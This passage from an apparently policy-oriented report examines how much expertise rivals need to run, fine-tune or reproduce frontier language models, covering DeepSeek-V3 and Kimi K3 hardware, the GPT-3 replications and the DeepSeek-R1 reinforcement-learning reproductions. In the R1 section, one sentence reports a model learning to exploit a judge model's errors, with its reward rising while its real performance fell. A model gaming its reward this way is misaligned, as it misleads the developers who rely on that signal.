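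| Chips | Total memory | DeepSeek-V3 (671 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 80 GB | 640 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 of 141 GB | 1,128 GB | Fits | Does not fit |
| 16 of 141 GB | 2,256 GB | Fits | Fits |
| 8 of 288 GB | 2,304 GB | Fits | Fits |
| 32 of 80 GB | 2,560 GB | Fits | Fits |

A rival short of memory can store each weight less precisely. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a large Korean model, compares versions with eight and four bits per weight. The four-bit version needs 370 GB instead of 646 GB, and its average score on eleven tests fell only from 78.95 to 78.19, although it lost about 2.5 points on each of two mathematics tests. DeepSeek-V3 at four bits would take about 336 GB and fit on eight 80 GB chips, which are too small for it at eight bits. Reducing the precision matters most if a developer stores its weights at 16 bits each. DeepSeek-V3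 in that format would take 1,342 GB, too much even for eight 141 GB chips.

K3 can even run on one personal computer. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Ingestion Tax*, used an Apple machine with 128 GB of memory, which read the experts it needed from disk for every token. Each token took 1.87 seconds, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about half an hour. To reach that speed, they had to change how the software handles the weights already in memory, which cut the time from 4.14 seconds per token. A simpler version of the same idea more than doubled the time taken by the slowest step. They therefore saved on equipment partly by using more expertise.

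### From eight chips to hundreds

These models are too large for a single chip, so each is split across chips that have to exchange results in every layer for every token. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 with 192 combinations of wiring, network settings and ways of dividing the model. On average, communication between chips took 89 per cent of the running time. The slowest combination took almost 16 times as long as the fastest. Some of that difference comes from the equipment itself, and a working system may behave differently from a simulation, but the choice of set-up clearly matters a good deal.

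The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes DeepSeek's own service, which is much larger than the eight-chip minimum and uses separate groups of chips for the two stages of answering a question. The first stage, prefill, reads the user's text, and its smallest unit has 32 chips. The second stage, decoding, writes the answer one token at a time, and its smallest unit has 320 chips. Together the two units have 352 chips, 44 times the minimum.

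Using so many chips lowers the cost per user. During decoding, a chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and fetching an expert takes as long for one token as for a hundred. The cheapest approach is therefore to gather tokens from many users that need the same expert and process them together. In DeepSeek's decoding unit, 256 chips each hold one expert and process that expert's tokens from every user. The other 64 hold extra copies of busy experts and an expert that every token uses. DeepSeek concedes in its report that a unit of this size might be a burden for small teams. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips in one closely connected system, according to Hyperstack, another company that rents out chips.

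Because decoding depends so much on memory, a rival can do it with chips that calculate slowly. *Think Before You Grid-Search* analyses a DeepSeek-type model running on 16 Nvidia H20s, chips that Nvidia slowed down to meet American export rules. With 64 users at once, the H20's memory speed limits decoding, rather than its reduced calculating speed. The reduced calculating speed does slow prefill. Export rules that limit only calculating speed therefore do less to stop a rival from running stolen weights than one might expect, though they may still slow the processing of long documents.

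### Moving to another make of chip

A model's weights are numbers that any chip can in principle multiply, but the fast routines for doing so are specific to each make of chip. Developers also often design a model around the chips they own. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, describes how they fitted the design to the limits of their hardware.

According to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the SGLang developers' guide to running the model, K3 can run on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. With Huawei's Ascend A3 series, the set-up takes 32 cards across four machines, and each card contains two processors. The guide does not explain the difference, but memory per card is probably part of the reason. K3 also needs 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, partly because of their memory.

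The Huawei version also lagged in features. K3 can call tools, which means it can use other software to run a search or a piece of code, and most agent work depends on this. SGLang's developers still listed tool calling as unsupported on Ascend chips in a version of the guide that refers to software from mid-September, at least seven weeks after K3's release. Huawei users also needed separate settings for memory and for moving data between chips. A capable team could write the missing tool-calling support itself, so its absence would only delay them.

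The guide's evidence on chips other than Huawei's is not much stronger. Only two set-ups had been fully checked for speed on the final weights, both on Nvidia's B300, and accuracy had not been remeasured for any. The guide gives no speeds for K3 on Huawei's Ascend chips, so the cost of moving to them remains unclear.

The team that moved DeepSeek's models to Huawei's chips had help from DeepSeek's own publications. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek arranged its models' experts on Nvidia's H800 chips and reports that each chip decoded 1,850 tokens a second. It calls these methods valuable references for the work on Huawei's system. A rival with stolen weights would lack such an account unless the thief also took internal documents. But once a team has moved one large model to Huawei's chips, it can reuse much of that work for the next model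 of similar design, which is absorptive capacity in Cohen and Levinthal's sense.

### Three levels of use

The expertise a rival needs to use the weights depends on its goal, which might be to run a model for a few analysts, provide a service for a whole country, or use the weights as a starting point for its own training. The equipment figures in the table come from the deployments above and the calculations below. The entries for staff and time are rough estimates because developers rarely publish how many people they needed.

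| | A few users | A national service | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | DeepSeek-V3: 8 chips of 141 GB. Kimi K3: 8 to 32 chips, depending on the make | DeepSeek-V3: at least 352 chips in DeepSeek's design, and about 1,800 in its own service | DeepSeek-V3: one 8-chip machine for a small add-on, about 100 chips of 80 GB to change all weights |
| Staff | One or two engineers who have run models on several chips before | A team that can program chips and networks and keep a service running day and night | Researchers who have trained large models, with engineers to support them |
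| Time | Days for a supported model, months or more for an unfamiliar one | Months | Days for one run, months with the trials before it |

The claim that weights need little expertise holds up well when the model serves only a few users, at least when public software supports it. Within days of K3's release, a user reported running it on 16 H200 chips in a post on Moonshot AI's page for the model. The model took 13 minutes to start and wrote 16.8 tokens a second for a single user, so a 1,000-token answer took about a minute. The cache had room for about 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the longest text K3 can handle.

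The user's difficulties show what "little expertise" means in practice. With vLLM, each chip held 130 GB of weights instead of the expected 98 GB or so, leaving almost no memory for the cache. When the user doubled the number of chips, the figure fell only to 127 GB, and the user concluded that the software was copying a large part of the model to every chip instead of dividing it up. With SGLang, the figure was 103 GB. Two other problems, with the network and with temporary files, needed small fixes. A beginner might have blamed the weight file or kept adding chips, but none of these fixes required knowing how to train a model.

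Rivals can rent chips instead of buying them, and Google Cloud published instructions for running K3 on its machines. A thief may hesitate to rent, because that would put the stolen file on somebody else's computers. The equipment also grows more expensive with each generation. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, for one of K3's predecessors, lists eight H200 chips as the minimum, whereas K3 needs 16.

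A stolen model is hardest to run when it is undocumented and has a new architecture. The rival then needs engineers like those who adapted vLLM to K3, and even they had help from the model's designers. Whether a lack of such engineers would stop the rival depends on whether the thief also took the code. Weights and code are likely to leak together, so a stolen model that nobody can run seems possible but unusual.

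A national service needs far more chips. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported that DeepSeek disclosed the costs of its own service on 1 March 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) puts the cost of one day at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 an hour per chip, which implies an average of 1,814 chips. The service generated 168 billion tokens that day, enough to give 67 million people 2,500 tokens each. If the whole cost is assigned to output, a million output tokens cost about 52 cents. The disclosed cost-profit ratio of 545 per cent is theoretical, because DeepSeek gave much of the service away or sold it at lower prices.

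The user with 16 H200 chips did much worse. At 54 simultaneous requests, the machines together produced 147 tokens a second. At the same rent of $2 an hour per chip, a million tokens would cost about $60, more than a hundred times DeepSeek's figure. The comparison is unfair because K3 uses almost three times as many weights per token as DeepSeek-V3, the H200 cannot calculate directly in K3's four-bit format, and output was still rising when the test stopped. But a large part of the difference must come from DeepSeek's scale and engineering.

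Some of that engineering is available to anyone if the model is public. vLLM's developers raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 of Nvidia's newer chips. They added a small model that predicts several tokens ahead, which K3 then checks all at once. The company Inferact trained and published this helper model. A rival with an unpublished model would have to train its own helper or accept the lower speed.

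Banerjee argues that a thief could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, since a state like Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. That seems right for a commercial service, but a government that wants a model for its army or ministries need not compete on price. It still needs the chips and people who can keep them working. For running a very large model, weights are therefore worth much more to a rival that already operates large services than to one that does not.

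### Training the model further

A rival may also want to adapt a stolen model, for example to its own language or to a technical field. The least demanding way is to leave the weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter. Spheron estimates that this takes about 1.5 times as much memory as running the model, or roughly 1,000 GB for DeepSeek-V3. That fits on eight 141 GB chips with little room to spare.

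Changing all the weights takes much more, because training has to keep several numbers for each of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek stored a precise copy of every weight in four bytes, the correction to it in another four, and two running averages of past corrections in two bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per weight:

671 billion × 12 bytes ≈ 8,050 GB

This is twelve times the size of the weight file and fills 101 chips of 80 GB before any training data pass through the model. Spheron's rule of thumb that full training takes four times the memory of inference gives much too low a figure here, because DeepSeek-V3's file uses only one byte per weight. In the same formats, K3 would need about 33,600 GB, or some 240 chips of 141 GB.

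The post-training computation itself can be quick. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took about 5,000 chip-hours, equivalent to two days on 104 chips, or about $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour. But these figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. A rival would also need to run validation experiments and notice details such as K3's number format. According to NVIDIA's description, Moonshot trained K3 with four-bit weights from an early stage of post-training. A rival that trained it further at higher precision and then compressed it again might therefore lose some quality.

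The claim that stolen weights take little expertise to use is mostly wrong when a rival wants to improve the model. A small team can train an adapter with public software, but improving a leading model substantially takes good data, a way to measure progress and experienced researchers. The weights supply none of these, unless the stolen model is good enough to do part of the research.

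## Reproducing GPT-3 from its published description

In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI kept the model private but published a long paper on how it had built it, which gave competitors much of what a thief would look for in a training recipe. The time they took to build something similar gives an idea of how useful a recipe is without the people who wrote it.

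### What the paper disclosed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's design almost completely. It gives the number of layers, 96, and the dimensions of each. GPT-3 used the same architecture as GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, except that some layers had a form of attention that needs less computation. The paper also lists the sizes and settings of seven smaller models, which a competitor could train first as a test.

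OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. About 60 per cent came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI had filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from other web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. The paper's appendices give the formula OpenAI used to decide which pages to keep and the main training settings, including the schedule for the learning rate, which determines how far each correction changes the weights.

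OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training code, weights or filtered data. The GPT-3 paper says little about its two book collections, Books1 and Books2, except that they came from the internet. It says even less about how OpenAI kept the training going. The list of contributors names one person who wrote fast routines for the chips, another who experimented with "loss scaling" and six who optimised the company's clusters, but the paper does not explain what they learned. This engineering was a large part of the work. One participant at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared such models to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different backgrounds.

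### Meta's OPT-175B

Researchers at Meta set out to match GPT-3 in size and performance, and published the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that they took most settings from OpenAI's paper and trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, which are newer than the V100s OpenAI used. They had to assemble their own data from public collections. They left out parts of one collection because these tended to destabilize training in a small model with 1.3 billion weights.

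Broken machines were the most frequent problem. Because the chips depend on each other's results, one failure can stop the whole run. At least 35 times in two months, the team had to restart the run by hand, which meant testing the machines, removing the faulty ones and resuming from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. They took more than 100 machines out of service. They estimate that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times, which brings the total to nearly two interruptions a day.

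The other problem was the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It should fall throughout training, but in Meta's run it repeatedly shot up and stayed up. Training with 16-bit numbers saves memory and time, but very small values round to zero. To prevent this, the program multiplies the loss by a large factor, which it reduces whenever a result becomes too big for the format. The team found a warning sign in this factor, which tended to collapse towards zero when training failed, while the values in the model's last layer grew.

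The team therefore went back to a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. Early in the run, they also tightened the limit on the size of a single correction from OpenAI's published value of 1.0 to 0.3. Some other remedies failed, including a simpler training algorithm that soon stopped making progress, so they switched back to the original one.

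Meta may have caused part of this trouble itself. Zhang and colleagues list a learning rate for their largest model that is twice the one in OpenAI's paper, and lowering it was the most reliable remedy.

Meta's OPT-175B came close to GPT-3. Its average score on 14 language tasks was about the same as GPT-3's when the models got no worked examples, but lower when they got some. Meta also published its training logbook. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier papers generally omitted such details, probably because testing every emergency change separately would have cost too much.

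### Tsinghua's GLM-130B

A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing started a similar project in December 2021. The aim was a model at least as good as GPT-3, though not a copy of it. The model, GLM-130B, learned from both Chinese and English text, partly by filling in gaps, and it had 130 billion weights so that it would run on a single machine with eight 40 GB chips. The group began by studying what others had published about models of this size. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) say in *GLM-130B* that they found little about the problems earlier teams had met.

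They admit that they significantly underestimated the difficulty. Training a model with 100 billion weights turned out to be quite different from training one with 10 billion, and more than 30 trial runs failed. Their month-by-month record for 2022 includes these problems:

| Month | Problem | Cause or repair |
|---|---|---|
| January | Machines failed at random | The team tested the hardware before each run |
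| February | Training was much slower than calculated | They rewrote routines for the chips and combined several operations into one |
| March | Training did not resume properly from checkpoints | The program that loads the data had not saved its random seed |
| April | The loss diverged after a week | Parts of the model used different random seeds, so the inputs did not match the correct answers |
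| May–June | The loss still diverged | They calculated one step of the attention mechanism with 32-bit numbers |
| May–June | The loss sometimes jumped later in training | They cut the corrections to the layer that turns tokens into numbers to a tenth |

The April fault shows why following a recipe takes capable staff. The mistake was in the program that loads the data, but a team that saw the loss diverge after a week could easily have blamed the model's design or the learning rate. No description of the model would have helped anyone find the mistake.

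The full training run for GLM-130B lasted from 6 May to 3 July 2022 and used 768 A100 chips. Hardware failures interrupted it many times, but the loss diverged only three times, late in training. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in school and university subjects, GLM-130B scored 0.9 percentage points higher than GPT-3.

### BLOOM

The largest team was BigScience, an international collaboration that grew out of work by the company Hugging Face and French language researchers. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed directly. The team trained a model with 176 billion weights in about three and a half months, using 384 A100 chips in a French public supercomputer (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*).

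BigScience had first experimented with a model of 104 billion weights on V100 chips, and the loss diverged beyond recovery. The team suspected the number format, float16, which cannot represent anything above 65,504. A larger result overflows, and the error spreads to the corrections. The A100 also supports bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which covers the same range as 32-bit numbers at lower precision. The problem disappeared when BigScience switched to the A100 and bfloat16. The loss jumped only once in the final run, and the model quickly recovered.

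Hardware failures did little harm either. One or two chips failed each week, but BigScience kept four spare machines ready and saved a checkpoint every three hours. A software bug and full disks caused longer stops of five to ten hours.

BigScience used two free programs, Megatron-LM from Nvidia and DeepSpeed from Microsoft, to divide the model among the chips. Its list of engineers includes the lead author on each program's original paper, so it could ask the people who knew the software best, much like the successful laser builders in Collins's study. BigScience did not consider a mixture-of-experts model, the design DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 later used, because no widely used program could train one at that scale on its type of chip.

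| | OPT-175B | GLM-130B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 992 A100s | 768 A100s | 384 A100s |
| Training time | About 2 months | About 2 months | About 3.5 months |
| People | 19 authors | 18 authors | Hundreds of contributors |
| Loss | Diverged repeatedly | Diverged three times | Jumped once and recovered |
| Compared with GPT-3 | Similar without examples, weaker with them | Slightly better on MMLU | About 12 points lower on MMLU |

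The MMLU comparison for BLOOM is based on scores from Zeng and colleagues. It is somewhat unfair, because BLOOM was trained on text in 46 languages and MMLU is in English. Still, the team with the smoothest training did not get the best model. Keeping the loss under control is necessary, but the result also depends on the data and many design choices.

### What the repairs show about the paper

Much of what these teams learned was not specific to GPT-3. Anyone who runs hundreds of chips for months must deal with broken machines, and the Tsinghua group made its own errors with random seeds. OpenAI's paper could not have prevented these problems.

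OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, the type of chip on which BigScience's smaller model had failed. These chips do not support the bfloat16 number format, so OpenAI must have kept the training stable some other way. Its contributors' list mentions work on "fully half-precision training", meaning training with 16-bit numbers, and the experiments on loss scaling. But Zeng and colleagues list GPT-3's method as "undisclosed" in their table comparing how developers stabilised their models. All three teams worked hard on this problem, and each found a different solution.

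Not all of this was tacit knowledge. Meta could write down what it did and when, and a thief with access to OpenAI's internal notes and code in 2020 might have found similar records. Such a thief would have had a considerable advantage over readers of the paper. A log is less helpful when something new goes wrong, because an inexperienced team still has to work out whether to lower the learning rate, go back to an earlier checkpoint or look for a bug.

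### How long the reproductions took

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises a 2022 study in which the researcher Ben Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier limited the study to language models that use all their weights for every token and took roughly as much compute to train as GPT-3, or more. He collected what was known about each model in a database and estimated many of the missing figures.

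The Google-owned laboratory DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published its paper. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself was OPT-175B, after 23 months. Cottier's estimates for the two projects are:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute including trials and earlier experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
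| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Duration of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

The ranges in brackets are those he considered 90 per cent likely to contain the true figure.

On these estimates, Meta spent about an eighth as much as OpenAI, but published information accounts for only part of the saving. Cottier (2022), in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, also credits cheaper computing and free software. Trials and earlier experiments remained expensive. Including them, the total cost was about three and a half times that of the final run at Meta and four times at OpenAI, although Meta's own rough estimate was only a factor of two.

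Only well-funded companies, and partnerships of companies with universities or governments, managed to build a model like GPT-3. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and acquiring the necessary expertise as the second.

### Skill, money or interest

A strong rival needed less time than the 23 months. Cottier estimates that Meta's project lasted 78 days, so Meta wasn't working on it for more than 20 of those months. Meta had been a large, well-funded AI developer since well before 2020. If it had urgently wanted a copy of GPT-3, it could probably have had one sooner, though it would have had to use older chips and less mature software.

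A copy has little commercial value for a company that can build something better, which is one reason for the lack of urgency. Before OPT-175B, most developers of such models modified the published methods to create their own models, which they did not release. DeepMind's seven months are therefore a better guide to what a leading laboratory could do, but Gopher may owe much to work DeepMind began before GPT-3 appeared.

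Money mattered more for the Tsinghua group. At first no organisation was willing to sponsor such a large project, and in March 2022 the group still did not have enough chips. On 26 April the Chinese company Zhipu AI offered to pay for them, and the full run started ten days later. Money was not the only constraint, because the group had spent the previous four months finding faults in trial runs. If it had had all the chips in January, it would have wasted many of them on runs that failed.

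Money and skill are also hard to separate because Cottier studied only developers that succeeded. His cases therefore cannot include a group that bought enough chips and failed for lack of skill. Groups without experienced staff may never have tried. The GPT-3 case does show that a capable team needed months rather than years once it had the chips, and that even this team ran into serious problems the GPT-3 paper had not mentioned.

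### Old recipes are getting easier

Reproducing GPT-3 would be much easier today. Training costs fall because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price.

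The fall in cost is clearest for GPT-2, which has only 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it in 2019 for about $43,000. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who exceeded GPT-2's score on a collection of tests in three hours for about $73. Karpathy used one rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and his own free program, nanochat. According to Willison's *nanochat*, the program had around 8,000 lines of code at launch and covered every stage from training the tokenizer to a web page for talking to the finished model. By March 2026, a better data set and other improvements had cut the training time to about two hours.

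A student who knows little about the subject can now follow this recipe, because experienced people have put their know-how into the program. Teaching material has improved too. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) presents a free library that combines a beginners' course with everything needed to pretrain a small language model.

Larger models are also far better documented than GPT-3 was. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the American non-profit institute Ai2, introduces models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Ai2 publicly released almost everything that OpenAI had kept back, including the training data, the code for data preparation, pretraining and post-training, the intermediate checkpoints and the training logs. A team that follows this recipe can compare its loss with Ai2's step by step and notice problems early. The Tsinghua group had no such reference when its loss diverged.

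But being able to train GPT-2 cheaply does not mean a beginner could train GPT-3. Karpathy's run used eight chips for three hours, or 24 chip-hours. If machines failed as often as they did at Meta, only about one such run in 600 would be interrupted. Someone could therefore train GPT-2 many times without learning how to recover an interrupted run on a thousand chips. Public software now handles much of the recovery, but someone still has to operate it.

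### The 2026 frontier

The skill needed to reproduce a method falls mainly after someone has published it, tested it and built it into free software. The most valuable thing to steal from a leading developer is a method that hasn't yet reached that stage. Software for older methods helps a rival with routine work, but the rival still has to fit the new method into that software and find the faults alone, as the Tsinghua group did in early 2022.

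Larger training runs also create new problems. BigScience lost one or two of its 384 chips a week. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would lose between one and three every hour. BigScience saved a checkpoint only every three hours. If the larger run did the same and each failure stopped it, it would hardly ever reach the next checkpoint. It needs other ways to recover, and few people have practised them.

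Pilz and colleagues expect the gap between leaders and followers to persist for similar reasons. Cheaper training lets more developers reach existing levels of performance, but it also lets those with the largest budgets reach new ones. Leading developers can widen the gap further with methods they keep secret. Pilz and colleagues' model mostly treats performance as determined by compute, though they note that using a great deal of compute well takes talented researchers.

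Leading developers may also publish less than they used to. In 2022, *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of Cottier's study, found that their researchers still had a strong incentive to publish details of architecture and training. But in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, he expected future leading models to spread differently from GPT-3. Ai2 has fully documented only models far smaller than Kimi K3, and Kimi K3's training data remain undisclosed.

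No outsider has shown that a small or inexperienced team can train a 2026 frontier model from a written recipe. The evidence from GPT-3 and its successors suggests that such a recipe would mostly help developers that already train large models, until public software supports the methods it describes. BigScience's experience gives a rough idea of how long that can take. In 2022 it lacked the software to train a mixture-of-experts model, and by the end of 2024 DeepSeek had published one, DeepSeek-V3.

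## Reproducing reasoning models from DeepSeek's published method

The first direct copy of GPT-3 appeared 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Competitors caught up much faster with a later OpenAI advance, the reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps let it try an approach, find an error and start again. They improve its results in mathematics and programming but make each answer more expensive.

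### From o1 to R1

The first widely known reasoning model was OpenAI's o1. *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025) dates it to September 2024. OpenAI described its training method only in general terms. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the o1 system card described large-scale reinforcement learning that trained the model to reason in a chain of thought. Competitors therefore knew what kind of training to try but had to work out the details themselves.

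In January 2025, four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper on the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with the December 2024 version of o1, using scores from OpenAI's reports because the team had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and o1 79.2. The two were also nearly level in competitive programming. R1 was somewhat weaker in graduate-level science, with 71.5 against 75.7, and much weaker on short factual questions, with 30.1 against 47.0. DeepSeek had caught up mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, which suit its training method best.

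### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of its V3 model and first built a trial model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. The training repeats five steps:

1. Choose a question with an answer that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task with tests.
2. Let the model write 16 answers to it.
3. Score each answer. A correct one earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for using the required format.
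4. Compare each score with the average of the 16.
5. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

The comparison in the fourth step uses this formula:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

- r_i is the score of answer i.
- G is the number of answers in the group, here 16.
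- std is the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how much they differ.
- A_i is the advantage of answer i. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Without the format reward, 4 correct answers among the 16 give a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are correct, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

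DeepSeek calls this method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an answer will score. In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was at the usual 0.95, but nearly as well once the researchers raised it to 1.0. A team that knew only the algorithm's name could easily have left the setting at 0.95 and concluded that PPO does not work.

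R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent in its answers, although this training included no examples of checking work. However, R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and later added about 800,000 further examples and a second round of reinforcement learning.

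### From 30 points to 50

The central idea of GRPO fits in one line, so R1 is a good test of how much a short secret is worth. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University, the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese company ByteDance tried to apply the idea two months after R1's release. They used Qwen2.5-32B, a public pretrained model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024 using its own method on the same model, so any difference in the results cannot come from the starting model.

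Their first attempt with GRPO scored 30. They then made five changes, one after another:

| Version | Score on AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, first attempt | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 | +6 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 | +2 |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Give every token the same weight | 42 | +1 |
| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50 | +8 |
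| DeepSeek's result, for comparison | 47 | |

The first change was to exclude answers that exceed the maximum length from training. The software cuts these answers off and would normally score them as failures, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point, which gives the model misleading feedback. Excluding them made training more stable and added six points.

The second change affects the limit in step 5. With the usual setting of 0.2, one update can raise a token's probability by about a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.9 can therefore become almost certain, while one at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Unlikely tokens therefore remain rare, and the model's answers to a question soon become nearly identical, which researchers call entropy collapse. This harms training because GRPO learns from differences between answers. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 but left the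 lower one at 0.2, since loosening the lower limit would have let some tokens' probabilities fall to zero.

The third change replaced the sudden penalty at the maximum length with a gradual one. The new penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long answers, and long gibberish was barely penalized. The fourth change gave every token the same weight. It added only one point, but Yu and colleagues found that it made training more stable.

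The last change deals with questions for which all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, because the model learns nothing from them. As the model improved, it answered more questions perfectly, so each step had fewer questions it could learn from. Yu and colleagues discarded the all-right and all-wrong questions and kept sampling until every question in the step had both right and wrong answers. This added eight points, the largest gain of any change, and the model reached the same performance sooner than without it. The final version needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

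### How much the published method left out

Yu and colleagues, a team of specialists, reached less than two-thirds of DeepSeek's score when they implemented its published method directly. They suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details from its paper, and noted that other groups had similar trouble.

But the 20 points they gained are an imperfect measure of what DeepSeek left out. DeepSeek may have reached 47 with different changes. Each change's contribution also depends on which others are already in place, and the table shows only one order. The gains of one or two points are uncertain because AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues averaged the scores over 32 attempts at the test, which reduces chance variation in the answers but does not show whether a second training run would have produced the same result.

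Some of the original gap may also come from data and settings. DeepSeek set the learning rate twice as high for its 32-billion-weight model and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. It did not release its training questions. Yu and colleagues collected 17,000 of their own and rewrote them so that every answer was a whole number, which a simple program can check more reliably than an expression with a root. If a problem had the answer 11 − 2√6, they asked for the sum of 11, 2 and 6, which is 19.

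A later, longer version of DeepSeek's paper supports the suspicion on at least one point. Guo and colleagues credit Zhibin Gou with a "large PPO clipping strategy" and describe the limit on each update as crucial. They set it to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, fifty times the usual 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 could then rise to about 0.11 in one update. DeepSeek and the ByteDance team had apparently both found the usual limit too strict, but the ByteDance team relaxed it only slightly, while DeepSeek practically removed it. The paper does not list this value among the settings for the 32-billion-weight model, so the looser limit may not explain any of the 17-point gap.

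A thief with access to DeepSeek's configuration files could have copied this number quickly, but it would have helped only a team that already had a working training system and could not understand why its model's answers were becoming identical.

Other knowledge is harder to copy. Yu and colleagues warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences over a training run, and that well-reasoned changes often failed to help. They therefore tracked several measures during training, including answer length and the variety of the model's output. The score on the training questions was a poor guide because it was often only weakly related to performance on new questions. A less experienced team might have taken a rising score as a sign that training was going well.

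Published methods can also include failures. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, notes that DeepSeek's paper records two failed early attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. Guo and colleagues also explain that they did not let another model judge the reasoning tasks because, during long training, the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. They saw this happen with the model they used to score helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while performance in competitive programming fell. A rival that reads this can avoid the same problem without first running into it in its own training.

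### Other reproductions

Hugging Face began an open reproduction, Open-R1, soon after DeepSeek published R1. It was needed because DeepSeek had released neither its data nor the code for processing it and training the model, as a participant points out in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum.

After a week, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* reported that the team had reproduced DeepSeek's scores on MATH-500, a collection of mathematics problems. At that point, the team had only tested the models that DeepSeek had published. According to the project's log, *Open R1*, the first parts of the training software followed on 2 February 2025. The team later released a dataset and reported that models trained on it matched DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller public models that DeepSeek had trained on the 800,000 examples it prepared for R1.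 Matching them is an achievement, but it is much easier than repeating the reinforcement learning that produced R1, because a distilled model learns from finished solutions.

By 2026 an individual could afford to experiment with this kind of training. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small study of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The full run used one rented A100 chip and cost $5.44. The code, settings, logs and exact version of the starting model were archived, but the trained weights were deliberately not kept, because anyone could recreate them in about five and a half chip-hours. A rival with access to these materials would therefore gain little by stealing the weights.

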